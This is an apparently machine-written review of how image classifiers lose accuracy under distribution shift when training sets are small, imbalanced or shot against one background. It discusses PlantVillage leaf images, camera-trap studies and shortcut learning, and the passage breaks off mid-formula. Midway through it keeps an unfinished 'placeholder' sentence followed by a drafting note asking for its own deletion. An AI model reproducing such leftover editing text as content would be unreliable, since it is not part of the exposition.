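# Robustness of vision models trained on scarce, imbalanced or uniform images

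## Three weaknesses of a training set and three kinds of shift

An image classifier is a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the species of an animal or the disease on a leaf. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled. Its robustness is how well its accuracy holds up on pictures taken in conditions that differ from those in the training set. Robustness is a practical concern in farming, wildlife monitoring and medicine, where labelled pictures are expensive and a training set may be small, imbalanced or taken in a single place.

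PlantVillage is a public collection of 54,309 photographs of healthy and diseased leaves from 14 crops. *An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) describes how technicians at research stations in the United States picked each leaf, laid it on grey or black paper outdoors and photographed it, typically four to seven times, while turning it. They then cropped away much of the background and rotated each picture so that the leaf tip pointed up. A farmer with a phone photographs the leaf while it is still on the plant, among other leaves and with soil or sky behind it, and does not crop or rotate the picture.

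Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained neural networks on part of PlantVillage and tested them on the rest. Their best network chose the correct label from 38 crop-and-disease pairs for 99.35% of the test pictures. On two small sets of pictures from online sources, such as agricultural advisory services, the best accuracies were 31.4% and 31.7%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. These figures are rough because the two sets totalled only 240 pictures, none of which came from farmers' own phones.

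Larger tests on field photographs have since found worse results. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on PlantVillage and tested it on PlantDoc, a collection of field photographs with cluttered backgrounds. The network's macro-F1 fell from 98.91 on PlantVillage to 11.46 on PlantDoc. (F1 combines precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct, with recall, the share of a class that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across classes, with each class weighted equally.) *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) compared seven models trained only on laboratory pictures. Two conventional image networks scored about 97 on laboratory pictures but 4.3 and 6.3 on field pictures. The best of the seven on field pictures, a model that handles both images and text, scored 24.6.

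Most of the drop comes from the mismatch between laboratory and field pictures, though part of it arises because field pictures are harder. When Mooraj and colleagues trained the same two conventional networks on field pictures instead, the networks scored 73.2 and 78.8 in the field but only about 13 on the clean laboratory pictures.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Training means adjusting a model $f$ until its average error on the training pictures is low. With $n$ pictures $x_i$, their labels $y_i$ and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ that charges a penalty for each wrong or unsure answer, the quantity to minimise is

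$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. The developer wants a low expected loss in use, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))]$, where the expectation runs over the deployment distribution, the mix of images and labels that the model meets in use. The average estimates this expectation well if the training pictures are a representative sample of that mix. Because every picture has the same weight, PlantVillage's 152 healthy potato leaves make up 0.3% of the total, and a model can fail on all of them with little effect on the average. The model can also use any cue that lowers the average, so a brown lesion and a patch of bare soil are equally good evidence of disease if they predict the label equally well in the training set. A cue that predicts the label in the training set but not in deployment is called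 a shortcut.

Developers hold back some pictures and test the model on them to check that it has learned more than the particular pictures it trained on. Many PlantVillage pictures show the same leaf from different angles, so Mohanty and colleagues kept all the pictures of one leaf on the same side of the split wherever they had a record of which pictures those were. But the held-out leaves still lay on the same paper and their pictures were cropped in the same way. This test measures in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on new pictures from the training conditions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on pictures from other conditions, and the difference between the two sets of images is a distribution shift. High ID accuracy is good evidence that a model hasn't just memorised its training pictures, but little evidence about whether it depends on something that the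 training and test pictures share.

### Few images, uneven counts, one background

A training set can be weak because it has few images, because the counts are uneven, or because all the images share one background. Uneven counts come in several forms, which are easier to tell apart if each image's record includes a nuisance attribute as well as its label. A nuisance attribute is a property that should not affect the label, such as the background, the camera or the hospital. A group is the set of images that share one label and one value of a nuisance attribute, such as healthy leaves photographed on a farm. The table gives invented counts for a two-label task with images from two sites, a working farm and a research station that uses grey boards as backgrounds.

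| Training set | Healthy, station | Diseased, station | Healthy, farm | Diseased, farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and even | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Few images | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uneven classes | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Uneven sites | 950 | 950 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven groups | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| One background | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The imbalance in the "uneven groups" row is easy to miss because the totals are equal, with 1,000 healthy and 1,000 diseased leaves, and 1,000 pictures from each site. A model that ignores the leaf and answers "diseased" whenever it detects a farm background gets 95% of held-out pictures right, but only 50% on a farm where half the leaves are healthy.

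Real collections usually have more than one weakness. For potatoes, PlantVillage has 1,000 pictures of early blight, 1,000 of late blight and 152 of healthy leaves, none of them taken in the field.

### The attribute framework

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, offer a way to say exactly what changes between training and deployment. They treat each image $x$ as the product of a list of attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, each with a finite set of possible values. One attribute, $y^l$, is the label. The others are nuisance attributes. The probability of meeting a given image with given attributes then splits into two factors:

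$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

The first factor is the mix of attributes, meaning how often each combination occurs. The second is the process that turns a combination into a picture. The central assumption is that only the mix changes. A blighted tomato leaf in noon sun against bare soil looks the same no matter who photographs it, but a research station may never photograph that combination, while a farmer may photograph it every day.

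They use a uniform test mix, in which every combination of attributes is equally common. This choice reflects a judgment that every combination matters, and few real deployments would have such a mix. They define three shifts relative to it.

**Spurious correlation.** Two attributes go together in training and are independent in the test mix. Formally, knowing attribute $y^b$ makes some value of $y^a$ more likely even when all the other attributes are known:

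$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a \mid y^1, \dots, y^b, \dots, y^K) > p_{\text{train}}(y^a \mid y^1, \dots, y^{b-1}, y^{b+1}, \dots, y^K).$$

A correlation between two attributes does the most harm when one of them is the label. In the "uneven groups" row, the probability of disease is 0.5 overall but 0.95 given a farm background. One common source of such correlations is capture bias, a link between the label and how the picture was taken. The camera, light or blur can affect the object as well as its background. In their experiments, Wiles and colleagues always include at least one picture that breaks the pattern. If every farm leaf were diseased and every station leaf healthy, there would be no way to tell from the pictures whether the task was to recognise disease or farms.

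**Low-data drift** occurs when some value $v$ of an attribute is much rarer in the training set than in the test set: $p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v)$. In the "uneven sites" row, farm pictures make up 5% of the training set but would make up 50% of a uniform test set.

**Unseen data shift.** The value never occurs in training but does occur at test time: $p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) = 0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v) > 0$. This is the extreme case of low-data drift, and it is common enough in practice to deserve its own name.

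With one label and one nuisance attribute, any change in the mix of labels and attributes is made up of one or more of these shifts. The frequency of a label is $p(y^l) = \sum_{y^a} p(y^l \mid y^a)\, p(y^a)$. Low-data drift and unseen data shift change $p(y^a)$, and spurious correlation changes $p(y^l \mid y^a)$.

### Where each weakness fits

Uneven groups produce spurious correlation and uneven sites produce low-data drift. Uneven classes fit less neatly, because there the rare value belongs to the label itself. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, count them as low-data drift all the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, keep them apart, and their formula makes the reason plain. They divide an image into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the lesion, and nuisance attributes $a$, and apply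 Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{p(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot p(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the leaf, which they take to be the same in training and deployment. A link between background and disease distorts the second. For a leaf with ambiguous symptoms in the "uneven groups" set, a farm background multiplies the probability of disease by 1.9 and the probability of health by 0.1. Uneven class counts change the third factor, $p(y)$, whatever the background. They are a shift only if the class proportions differ in deployment. If 95% of the leaves on the farm are healthy, a training set with the same proportion matches deployment, but it still contains few diseased leaves to learn from.

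A single background is also an awkward fit for unseen data shift. Wiles and colleagues require the training set to contain more than one value of the attribute, so that the model has a chance to learn that the attribute does not matter. A set with one background does not meet this condition. Jeon and colleagues and Yang and colleagues define the shift more loosely, without this requirement, and a single background is the extreme case under their definitions. A perfectly constant background cannot be a shortcut, since it is the same for every label, but nothing in training penalises a model that works only on that background. PlantVillage is a borderline case because its images have two colours of background paper but only one kind of setting.

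Shifts are defined by proportions, and a set of 20 pictures can have the same proportions as a set of 2,000, so scarcity is not itself a shift. Wiles and colleagues therefore treat dataset size as a condition under which a shift occurs, and vary the total while holding the rare share fixed at one in a thousand. A smaller total makes each shift worse because it leaves fewer rare examples, so that a one-in-a-thousand background appears ten times among 10,000 pictures but only once among 1,000.

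### Four datasets

Besides PlantVillage, research on these problems often uses three other collections: ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17. ImageNet is a large general collection of photographs, best known for a contest in which models sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Developers often train a network on it before turning to a small dataset of their own. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provides versions of the other two that record where each picture came from. In these versions, iWildCam has 203,029 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and Camelyon17 has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled for whether it contains tumour.

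Koh and colleagues call the camera or the hospital a domain. They use "domain generalization" for cases where all the test domains are new, which corresponds to unseen data shift, and "subpopulation shift" for cases where the domains are familiar and only their proportions change. They note that the distinction can be unclear when a test domain appears in training but very rarely. Jeon and colleagues cite iWildCam as an example of two shifts at once because its standard test uses new cameras and its species counts are uneven.

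Researchers can also use the same pictures to create a shift deliberately. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, Wiles and colleagues paired one label with three hospitals and the other label with the remaining two, then added a chosen number of pictures that broke the pairing. For low-data drift, they limited the number of pictures from certain hospitals, and for unseen data shift, they set that number to zero.

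### When the deployment distribution is unknown

A developer who knew the deployment mix could correct for much of this. The standard correction weights each training picture by $p(y^{1:K}) / p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})$, the frequency of its attributes in deployment divided by their frequency in training. In the "uneven sites" set, a farm picture would get weight 10 if deployment were split evenly between the sites, and weight 20 if it were all farm. A developer who doesn't know the deployment frequencies can't tell which weight is right, and usually assumes that all combinations of attributes are equally common. Reweighting can't correct for a background that never occurs in training, because the denominator is zero.

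Unlabelled pictures from the deployment site would be enough for some corrections. MIT's lecture notes placeholder

*(Correction: the bracketed placeholder above is my drafting slip. Delete that unfinished paragraph and this note; the text continues below.)*

Some corrections need only unlabelled pictures from the deployment site. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* describe how to weight training examples, individually or by class, so that their features resemble those of the deployment data. A developer who has no such pictures can't use either method, and can't use deployment accuracy to choose between models or training settings. The developer has to rely on general knowledge, such as that farms have soil and shadows, and on whatever variety the training set already has. Koh and colleagues included pictures from more than 200 cameras in iWildCam's training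 set to provide that variety.

The framework does not cover some failures. It assumes a fixed list of labels, so it cannot account for new classes. A model trained on PlantVillage, for example, will give a cassava leaf one of 38 labels, all of them wrong. The framework also assumes that labels keep their meaning. If two hospitals drew the line between tumour and normal tissue differently, the correct label for the same patch could depend on the hospital. MIT calls this concept shift and notes that it cannot be measured with unlabelled deployment data. Unrecorded attributes cause a subtler problem. If the list of attributes includes the site but not the camera, a new phone on the same farm changes how a given combination of attributes looks, which the framework assumes cannot happen. Adding the camera to the list restores this assumption, but developers can only add attributes they think of.

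## How uniform backgrounds and capture conditions mislead a model

When the background varies with the label, a model can use it as a shortcut for predicting the label. When the background is the same in every image, training doesn't determine how the model will respond to a new one. Capture bias, which comes from conditions such as lighting and camera settings, is harder to remove than either problem because it also changes how the object looks, so cutting out the background doesn't eliminate it. Many datasets have more than one of these problems, and a single drop in accuracy rarely shows which one caused it.

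### Backgrounds that vary and backgrounds that do not

A toy model makes the difference plain. Suppose it scores how likely a leaf is to be diseased as

$$s = w\,x_{\text{core}} + u\,b + c,$$

where $x_{\text{core}}$ measures the lesions, $b$ measures the brightness of the background, and training chooses the numbers $w$, $u$ and $c$. If diseased leaves usually lie on darker paper, a negative $u$ lowers the training loss, and the model has a shortcut. This can happen even when the lesions are good evidence by themselves, since a second clue makes the scores more certain.

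Suppose every training picture has the same background brightness $b_0$. The last two terms then add the same amount, $u b_0 + c$, to every score. The training pictures determine only this sum, so $u = 0$ fits them as well as $u = 5$ with $c$ adjusted to match. On a farm where the brightness is $b_1$, every score shifts by $u(b_1 - b_0)$, which can be large because the training pictures don't keep $u$ small. The slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is $b_0$ times its slope with respect to $c$, so an update that changes $c$ generally moves $u$ away from its starting value too.

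A second background changes this, provided that it appears equally often with healthy and diseased leaves. A nonzero $u$ then adds variation to the scores that has nothing to do with the label. This raises the average loss, so training pushes $u$ towards zero. That is the reason for the condition, set by Wiles and colleagues, that training include more than one value $v$ of the attribute:

$$\big|\{v : p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) > 0\}\big| > 1.$$

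Two background values are the minimum, and they don't guarantee that a model will ignore the background. The condition doesn't consider labels, so a dataset with every healthy leaf on grey paper and every diseased leaf on black paper would satisfy it and still produce a shortcut. Using similar backgrounds is also risky because a real network has millions of weights, compared with the toy model's three, and may ignore the difference between grey and black paper but still respond to soil.

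Capture bias, unlike background bias, can affect the subject itself. If a team photographs all its late-blight leaves on one cloudy afternoon, for example, the light gives both the leaves and the paper behind them a blue tint. Cutting out the leaves and pasting them onto black removes the paper, but the tint on the leaves still predicts the label.

### Eight pixels from the border

PlantVillage's backgrounds, sheets of grey and black paper, look uninformative to a person but help predict the label. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced each picture to eight pixels, together less than 0.1% of the background, taking one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Noyan then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 80% of these records with default settings. The model chose the correct label out of 38 for 49.0% of the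 remaining records.

Noyan compares this with 2.6%, the accuracy of random guessing when all 38 classes are equally common. But PlantVillage's classes vary widely in size. The largest, orange leaves with the disease huanglongbing, has 5,507 pictures, or 10.1% of the total, according to *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026). A model that always chose that class would score 10.1%. The forest did nearly five times better, so the finding holds under this stricter comparison.

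As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits centred on a plain background. The forest scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. This is good evidence that the procedure doesn't produce high accuracy by itself, but the control is an easy one because the border of an MNIST image contains almost no information of any kind. Leaf photographs taken in random order, with paper and light unrelated to the class, would be a harder control.

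Two features of the design may have raised the 49.0%. First, Noyan split the pictures at random, so two pictures of the same leaf, on the same sheet and in the same light, could fall on opposite sides of the split. The forest could then match one to the other without finding anything common to the whole class. Second, a long leaf in a tightly cropped picture might reach the border, so that some of the eight pixels record leaf instead of paper. Keeping each leaf's pictures on the same side of the split, as Mohanty and colleagues did where they could, would show how much of the result carries over to new leaves.

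The eight-pixel result could also reflect either or both of two causes that need different remedies. If technicians used black paper more often for some classes, the paper is a shortcut and masking it would remove the problem. If the light or the camera differed between classes, the difference affects the leaf as well as the paper, so masking the paper would not remove it. Noyan attributes the result mainly to capture bias because plain paper has no natural connection with any disease. That argument rules out a natural link, such as the one between fish and water, but not an accidental link between paper colour and class.

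### Why removing the background is not enough

To study blur, one of the capture conditions, Noyan calculated a single blur value for each whole picture, for the leaf alone and for the background alone, and trained a random forest on each set of values. The forests were 11.7%, 10.0% and 10.8% accurate, respectively. Noyan concludes that isolating the leaf from its background leaves about as much bias as before.

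The three scores are similar, but they are weak evidence of any bias. A model given only the blur of the leaf did no better than always guessing the largest class, which would score 10.1%. The scores don't show that blur is harmless either, because a default random forest given one useless number tends to guess classes roughly in proportion to their frequency, which would score about 4.7% on the class counts in Hilal and colleagues. Blur may carry some information about the label, but this test can't measure how much.

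Mohanty and colleagues offer more direct evidence that capture conditions changed how the leaves look in the images. They used a script to make a second version of PlantVillage with every leaf cut out from its background. The script also corrected colour casts, which tint both leaf and paper and which they describe as very strong in some subsets of the collection. They don't report how closely the casts correlated with the labels, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown.

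Their best network reached an F1 of 0.9934 on held-out pictures in the original version and 0.9925 in the cut-out version. Whatever information the background contains, the network could evidently do well within PlantVillage without it. But removing the background did not solve the problem outside PlantVillage, since one of the two scores of about 31% on online pictures came from a network trained on cut-out leaves.

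Backgrounds don't explain all of the fall in accuracy from 99% to 31%. PlantVillage shows single leaves face up, while many diseases appear on other parts of the plant. The network also had to name the crop, which a farmer already knows. When Mohanty and colleagues supplied the crop's name and kept only crops with at least two possible labels, accuracy on the first online set was 47.8%, against 22.5% for guessing.

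They expected that more, and more varied, pictures would be enough to raise the score substantially. Noyan objects that extra pictures taken in the same way repeat the same link between label and capture conditions. Pictures from other places can add a new link if some classes come only from fields and others only from laboratories.

### Swapping the background behind an object

In everyday photographs, the background is often related to the object, as water is to fish. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image networks depend on that relationship. They built a dataset from ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, and an equal number of pictures in each. Random guessing therefore scores 11.1%, and unlike in PlantVillage, no large class complicates the comparison. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds and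 recombined them.

Networks trained on pictures with the object covered up scored about 40% to 50% on complete pictures. Like Noyan's eight pixels, this result shows how much information a background contains, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses. To measure that, Xiao and colleagues trained five networks on complete pictures and tested them on pictures without the object. These networks scored between 42% and 46%, so networks do learn to use the background in ordinary training.

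To test whether networks rely on the background even when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and onto one from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The gap was 13 to 22 percentage points across all five networks trained on the nine classes. It was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why it was smaller.

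They also searched for the worst background for each object and found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure assumes an adversary who can choose from many backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often a network would fail in normal use. The random-background gap is a better guide to the effect of a mismatch that happens by chance.

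More data of the same kind raised accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged when Xiao and colleagues varied the training set from a quarter of its original size to four times that size. This fits the toy model, in which extra pictures reduce $u$ only if they weaken the link between background and label. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds nearly closed the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

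Backgrounds can also sometimes be useful evidence, particularly when the object is blurred or distorted. An ordinary network needed the background to classify about 35% of the unedited test pictures correctly. More accurate ImageNet networks tended to be both better at classifying backgrounds alone and less easily misled by wrong ones. Relying on a background is a fault if its link with the label won't hold in deployment. The link between fish and water mostly will, but a link between a label and grey paper won't hold in a farmer's field.

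Pictures with the object covered are also an imperfect test of how much a model relies on backgrounds, because the size of the covering patch is a clue to the object's class. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on these pictures, although it had never seen a real background in training. Some of the 40% to 50% accuracy may therefore come from the patch.

### A three-condition test for leaves

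Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, applied a related test to 20,638 PlantVillage pictures of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. They prepared three versions of the same 3,109 test pictures: the original, the leaf alone on black, and the background alone with the leaf blacked out. Their network scored 98.97%, 96.62% and 23.58% respectively. They summarise the result in a background bias coefficient,

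$$\text{BBC} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{background}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}} = \frac{98.97 - 23.58}{98.97} = 0.762.$$

Despite the name, a higher value means less dependence on the background.

The network keeps 97.6% of its accuracy with the leaf alone and 23.8% with the background alone. These shares add up to more than 100% because the leaf and the background contain some of the same information. The coefficient of 0.762 therefore doesn't support Molhi and colleagues' conclusion that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf.

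The coefficient's scale is also misleading. The largest class makes up 15.5% of the images, so a network that ignored the background and always predicted that class when the leaf was missing would have a coefficient of about 0.84. The network tested on backgrounds alone did more than fall back on a common class, because its macro-F1 was 0.259, while always predicting the largest class would give about 0.02.

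It is unclear what the network used in those pictures. Blacking out a leaf leaves a leaf-shaped hole, and Molhi and colleagues acknowledge that its outline can help identify the crop. Their method of finding the leaf also leaks information, because it selects pixels within fixed ranges of colour and brightness and can miss yellow or brown tissue. A missed lesion then appears in the "background" picture instead of the leaf-only one. They argue that comparisons remain valid because all the conditions use the same masks. But if the masks fail more often on diseased leaves, the errors carry information about the label.

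The leaf-only score of 96.62% is also ambiguous. Masking does not remove capture bias, so a network could reach this score by recognising symptoms, or partly by recognising the tint and focus of the leaf. The masked images also still have a black background, and this network had seen leaves on black during training. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random noise backgrounds, and doing the same here would show whether the choice of black matters.

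Molhi and colleagues had trained the network in this test on equal parts original pictures, leaves on black and leaves on random backgrounds, to make it depend less on the background. They did not run the three conditions on their earlier network, which had trained only on original pictures and scored 99.13%. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 0.762 result how much an ordinary network depends on PlantVillage's backgrounds, or how much training on altered backgrounds helped. They also left field photographs to later work, so the test gives no direct estimate of accuracy on a farm.

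### Familiar and unfamiliar camera sites

Edited pictures change one thing at a time, while a new site changes the background, the light and often the camera together. Researchers can measure the combined effect with camera traps, because each one photographs the same scene for months. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on ten locations and tested it on pictures taken at the same ten on different days, and on pictures from nine new locations. Because all the locations were in one region, the animals were largely the same.

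| Test pictures | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Within the training set, however, each location had its own mix, which makes the scenery a clue to the species. Cropping removes most of the scenery and roughly halves the difference in percentage points. But the relative increase in error at new locations is larger for crops (140%) than for whole pictures (115%). The crops still contain some background, and any effects of the light, viewing angle and camera remain. Some cameras used infrared at night and others used a white flash.

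Extra pictures from the same places brought little improvement. In a supplementary experiment with cropped animals, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each location, and accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively. They also varied the number of training locations from one to ten and, after accounting for the number of pictures, found stable results beyond two. Two values of an attribute may therefore satisfy the formal condition without being enough in practice, and even ten were not enough in this experiment. They expected the gap to narrow with many more locations.

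Finding an animal transferred to new locations better than naming it. Separate networks learned to draw a box around any animal and were scored by mean average precision, which rewards finding animals without false alarms. One network scored 77.1 at familiar locations and 70.2 at new ones. With the best frame from each burst of pictures, its scores were almost equal, at 84.8 and 84.1.

Developers still often report a model's performance only at the sites where its training pictures were taken. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) released a detector for British wildlife with a mean average precision of 0.984 on pictures from the same pool of sites and cameras as its training set. They say its performance at new sites remains to be tested. They also describe a more encouraging result from Gabon, where a model reached 90% accuracy on pictures from 227 camera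 stations not used in its training.

### Laboratory and field pictures of the same crops

The comparison by Mooraj and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for plant disease, because they trained each model on laboratory pictures, on field pictures and on both. The table shows macro-F1 for three of their models: ResNet-50, a conventional image network; CLIP, which was pretrained to match pictures with captions and here has a linear classifier on top; and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model that writes its answer as text.

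| Training pictures | ResNet-50, lab | ResNet-50, field | CLIP, lab | CLIP, field | Qwen, lab | Qwen, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and field | 97.2 | 69.9 | 95.6 | 74.5 | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| Laboratory only | 96.7 | 4.3 | 95.8 | 11.0 | 94.1 | 24.6 |
| Field only | 13.4 | 73.2 | 17.4 | 77.0 | 20.7 | 73.8 |

Testing on laboratory pictures reveals almost nothing of the problem. ResNet-50 scores about 97 on them whether or not its training included field pictures, but its score on field pictures is 69.9 with that training and 4.3 without it. The network did slightly better in the field after training on field pictures alone than after training on both kinds.

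The 4.3 is partly due to how the score is calculated. A network can't predict a class that was missing from its training set, so each missing class adds a zero to the average. Mooraj and colleagues don't say how many classes were missing, but their list of sources allows an estimate. The laboratory pictures come from PlantVillage, which has 38 classes, and from collections of rice and olive leaves, which have four and three. Together these cover about 45 of the 65 classes in the full dataset, so about 20 classes have only field pictures.

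These missing classes can't explain the collapse. One of the field sources is PlantDoc, and all 27 PlantDoc classes listed by Hilal and colleagues also occur in PlantVillage, so the network could learn at least 27 of the field classes from laboratory pictures. Even if the average covered all 65 classes and the other 38 all scored zero, the mean for the 27 shared classes would be only $4.3 \times 65/27$, or about 10. The network therefore fails in the field even on diseases it has learned from laboratory pictures. Missing classes also lower the laboratory scores of the models trained on field pictures, so 13.4 likewise exaggerates the effect of the setting alone.

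A further analysis avoids the problem by using only models trained on both kinds of picture, and only classes with at least 11 field pictures in the test set. For 12 classes with a balanced mix of training pictures, the conventional network's mean F1 was 0.938 on laboratory pictures and 0.820 on field pictures. For eight classes whose training pictures came mostly from laboratories, it was 0.985 on laboratory pictures and 0.721 on field pictures. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because no class had more than 23 field test pictures and the two groups contain different diseases. But the mostly laboratory classes scored higher than the balanced ones on laboratory pictures and lower on field pictures, even though the training data included some field pictures of every class.

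## What goes wrong when images are few

A model trained on few images makes more mistakes everywhere, including on new pictures from the training conditions. It may also lose more accuracy when the conditions change. To keep the two effects apart, let $R_{\text{ID}}(f)$ be the model's expected loss on new pictures from the training conditions and $R(f)$, as before, its expected loss in deployment. Then

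$$R(f) = R_{\text{ID}}(f) + \big[R(f) - R_{\text{ID}}(f)\big].$$

A held-out test measures the first term, which includes the estimation error caused by learning from a limited sample. The bracketed term is the extra loss under shift.

### Rare species and new camera sites

In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) studied 47,279 pictures from 36 locations in Alberta. Parks Canada staff had sorted them into 55 classes of animals, human activities and empty frames. In one experiment, the researchers tested six networks on a random 10% of the pictures, so the test and training pictures came from the same locations. The table shows the recall of the best network.

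| Training pictures of the class | Number of classes | Mean recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 41 | 0.750 | 0.329 |
| 500 to 999 | 6 | 0.874 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 or more | 8 | 0.971 | 0.014 |

Rare classes do worse on average, as estimation error would predict, but their measured recall is imprecise because they have so few test pictures. Of the 41 classes in the smallest band, 37 have fewer than ten. Even if all 41 had a true recall of exactly 0.75, their measured recall would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Much of the variation among rare classes may therefore come from the small test sets and not from the network.

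Schneider and colleagues suggest 1,000 images per species as a rough guideline. Pretrained models have improved since then, and Fergus (2026) found in *Standing on Open Shoulders* that training on about 150 images per class gave out-of-distribution accuracy similar to training on ten times as many.

In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues trained on 80% of the locations and tested on the rest, rotating through five splits. The best network's accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 95.6% at familiar locations. New scenery probably explains only part of the difference. The cameras take bursts of five pictures, one second apart, and the first experiment randomly split individual pictures rather than whole bursts. For a test picture from a complete burst, the chance that the other four also landed in the test set is only 1 in 10,000, so the 95.6% partly reflects near-copies in the training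 set. Some species also appeared at only a few locations, so splitting by location could leave a test species out of the training set entirely.

Schneider and colleagues didn't vary the size of the whole training set, so their results don't show whether scarcity widens the gap between familiar and new locations.

### Eighty leaves and four exceptions

Suppose a team has 80 leaf photographs, 40 of healthy leaves and 40 of diseased ones. Of the healthy leaves, 38 have a station background and 2 have a farm background, and the numbers are reversed for the diseased leaves. The background then matches the label in all but four photographs (95%).

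A classifier that uses only the background is right whenever the background matches the label, so its accuracy equals the share of test pictures where the two match. The table compares it with a classifier that also memorises the four exceptions, perhaps by a torn edge or an odd shadow, and with one that classifies every leaf correctly.

| Classifier | The 80 training pictures | New pictures, same link | New pictures, no link | New pictures, link reversed |
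|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Background plus four memorised pictures | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Perfect reading of the leaf | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two classifiers perform equally well on the training set. On a held-out test set with the same link, their scores differ by five points on average, but a team with 80 training pictures may have only 20 for testing. A random set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case both classifiers score 100%.

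The number of exceptions in the training set also depends on chance. If 5% of the pictures the team could take are exceptions, a random sample of 80 will include four on average but has a 9% chance of including one or none. A random sample of 8,000 would include about 400, and that number would rarely vary by more than 10%.

Researchers use almost the same design on medical images. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) describes a training set in which the label and a second attribute agree 95% of the time, and test sets in which this link is the same, absent or reversed. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, applied a similar design to chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. How much the models relied on shortcuts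 depended on how strong the link was in training.

### When memorising is cheap

Modern networks can easily memorise four pictures. An overparameterised model has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it needs to fit every training example. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested what such models do with exceptions.

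The researchers used two image collections, each with a shortcut. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the shortcut is a water or land background. They gave rare groups extra weight in training, so that every group counted equally, and then varied model size. They measured worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the model does worst.

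The smallest CelebA model misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest models made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while no model large enough to fit the whole training set did better than 42.4%. Average test error fell as models grew on both datasets, so a developer who checked only the average would have chosen a large model.

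Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. They prove a version of this for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The inputs are a core feature, a shortcut feature and many random noise features. Among all the models that fit the training set with a fixed safety margin, training tends towards the one with the smallest norm $\|w\|$, the length of the list of weights. Memorising an example means putting weight on its particular noise, which adds to the norm. Up to constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$, a model that uses only the shortcut can achieve

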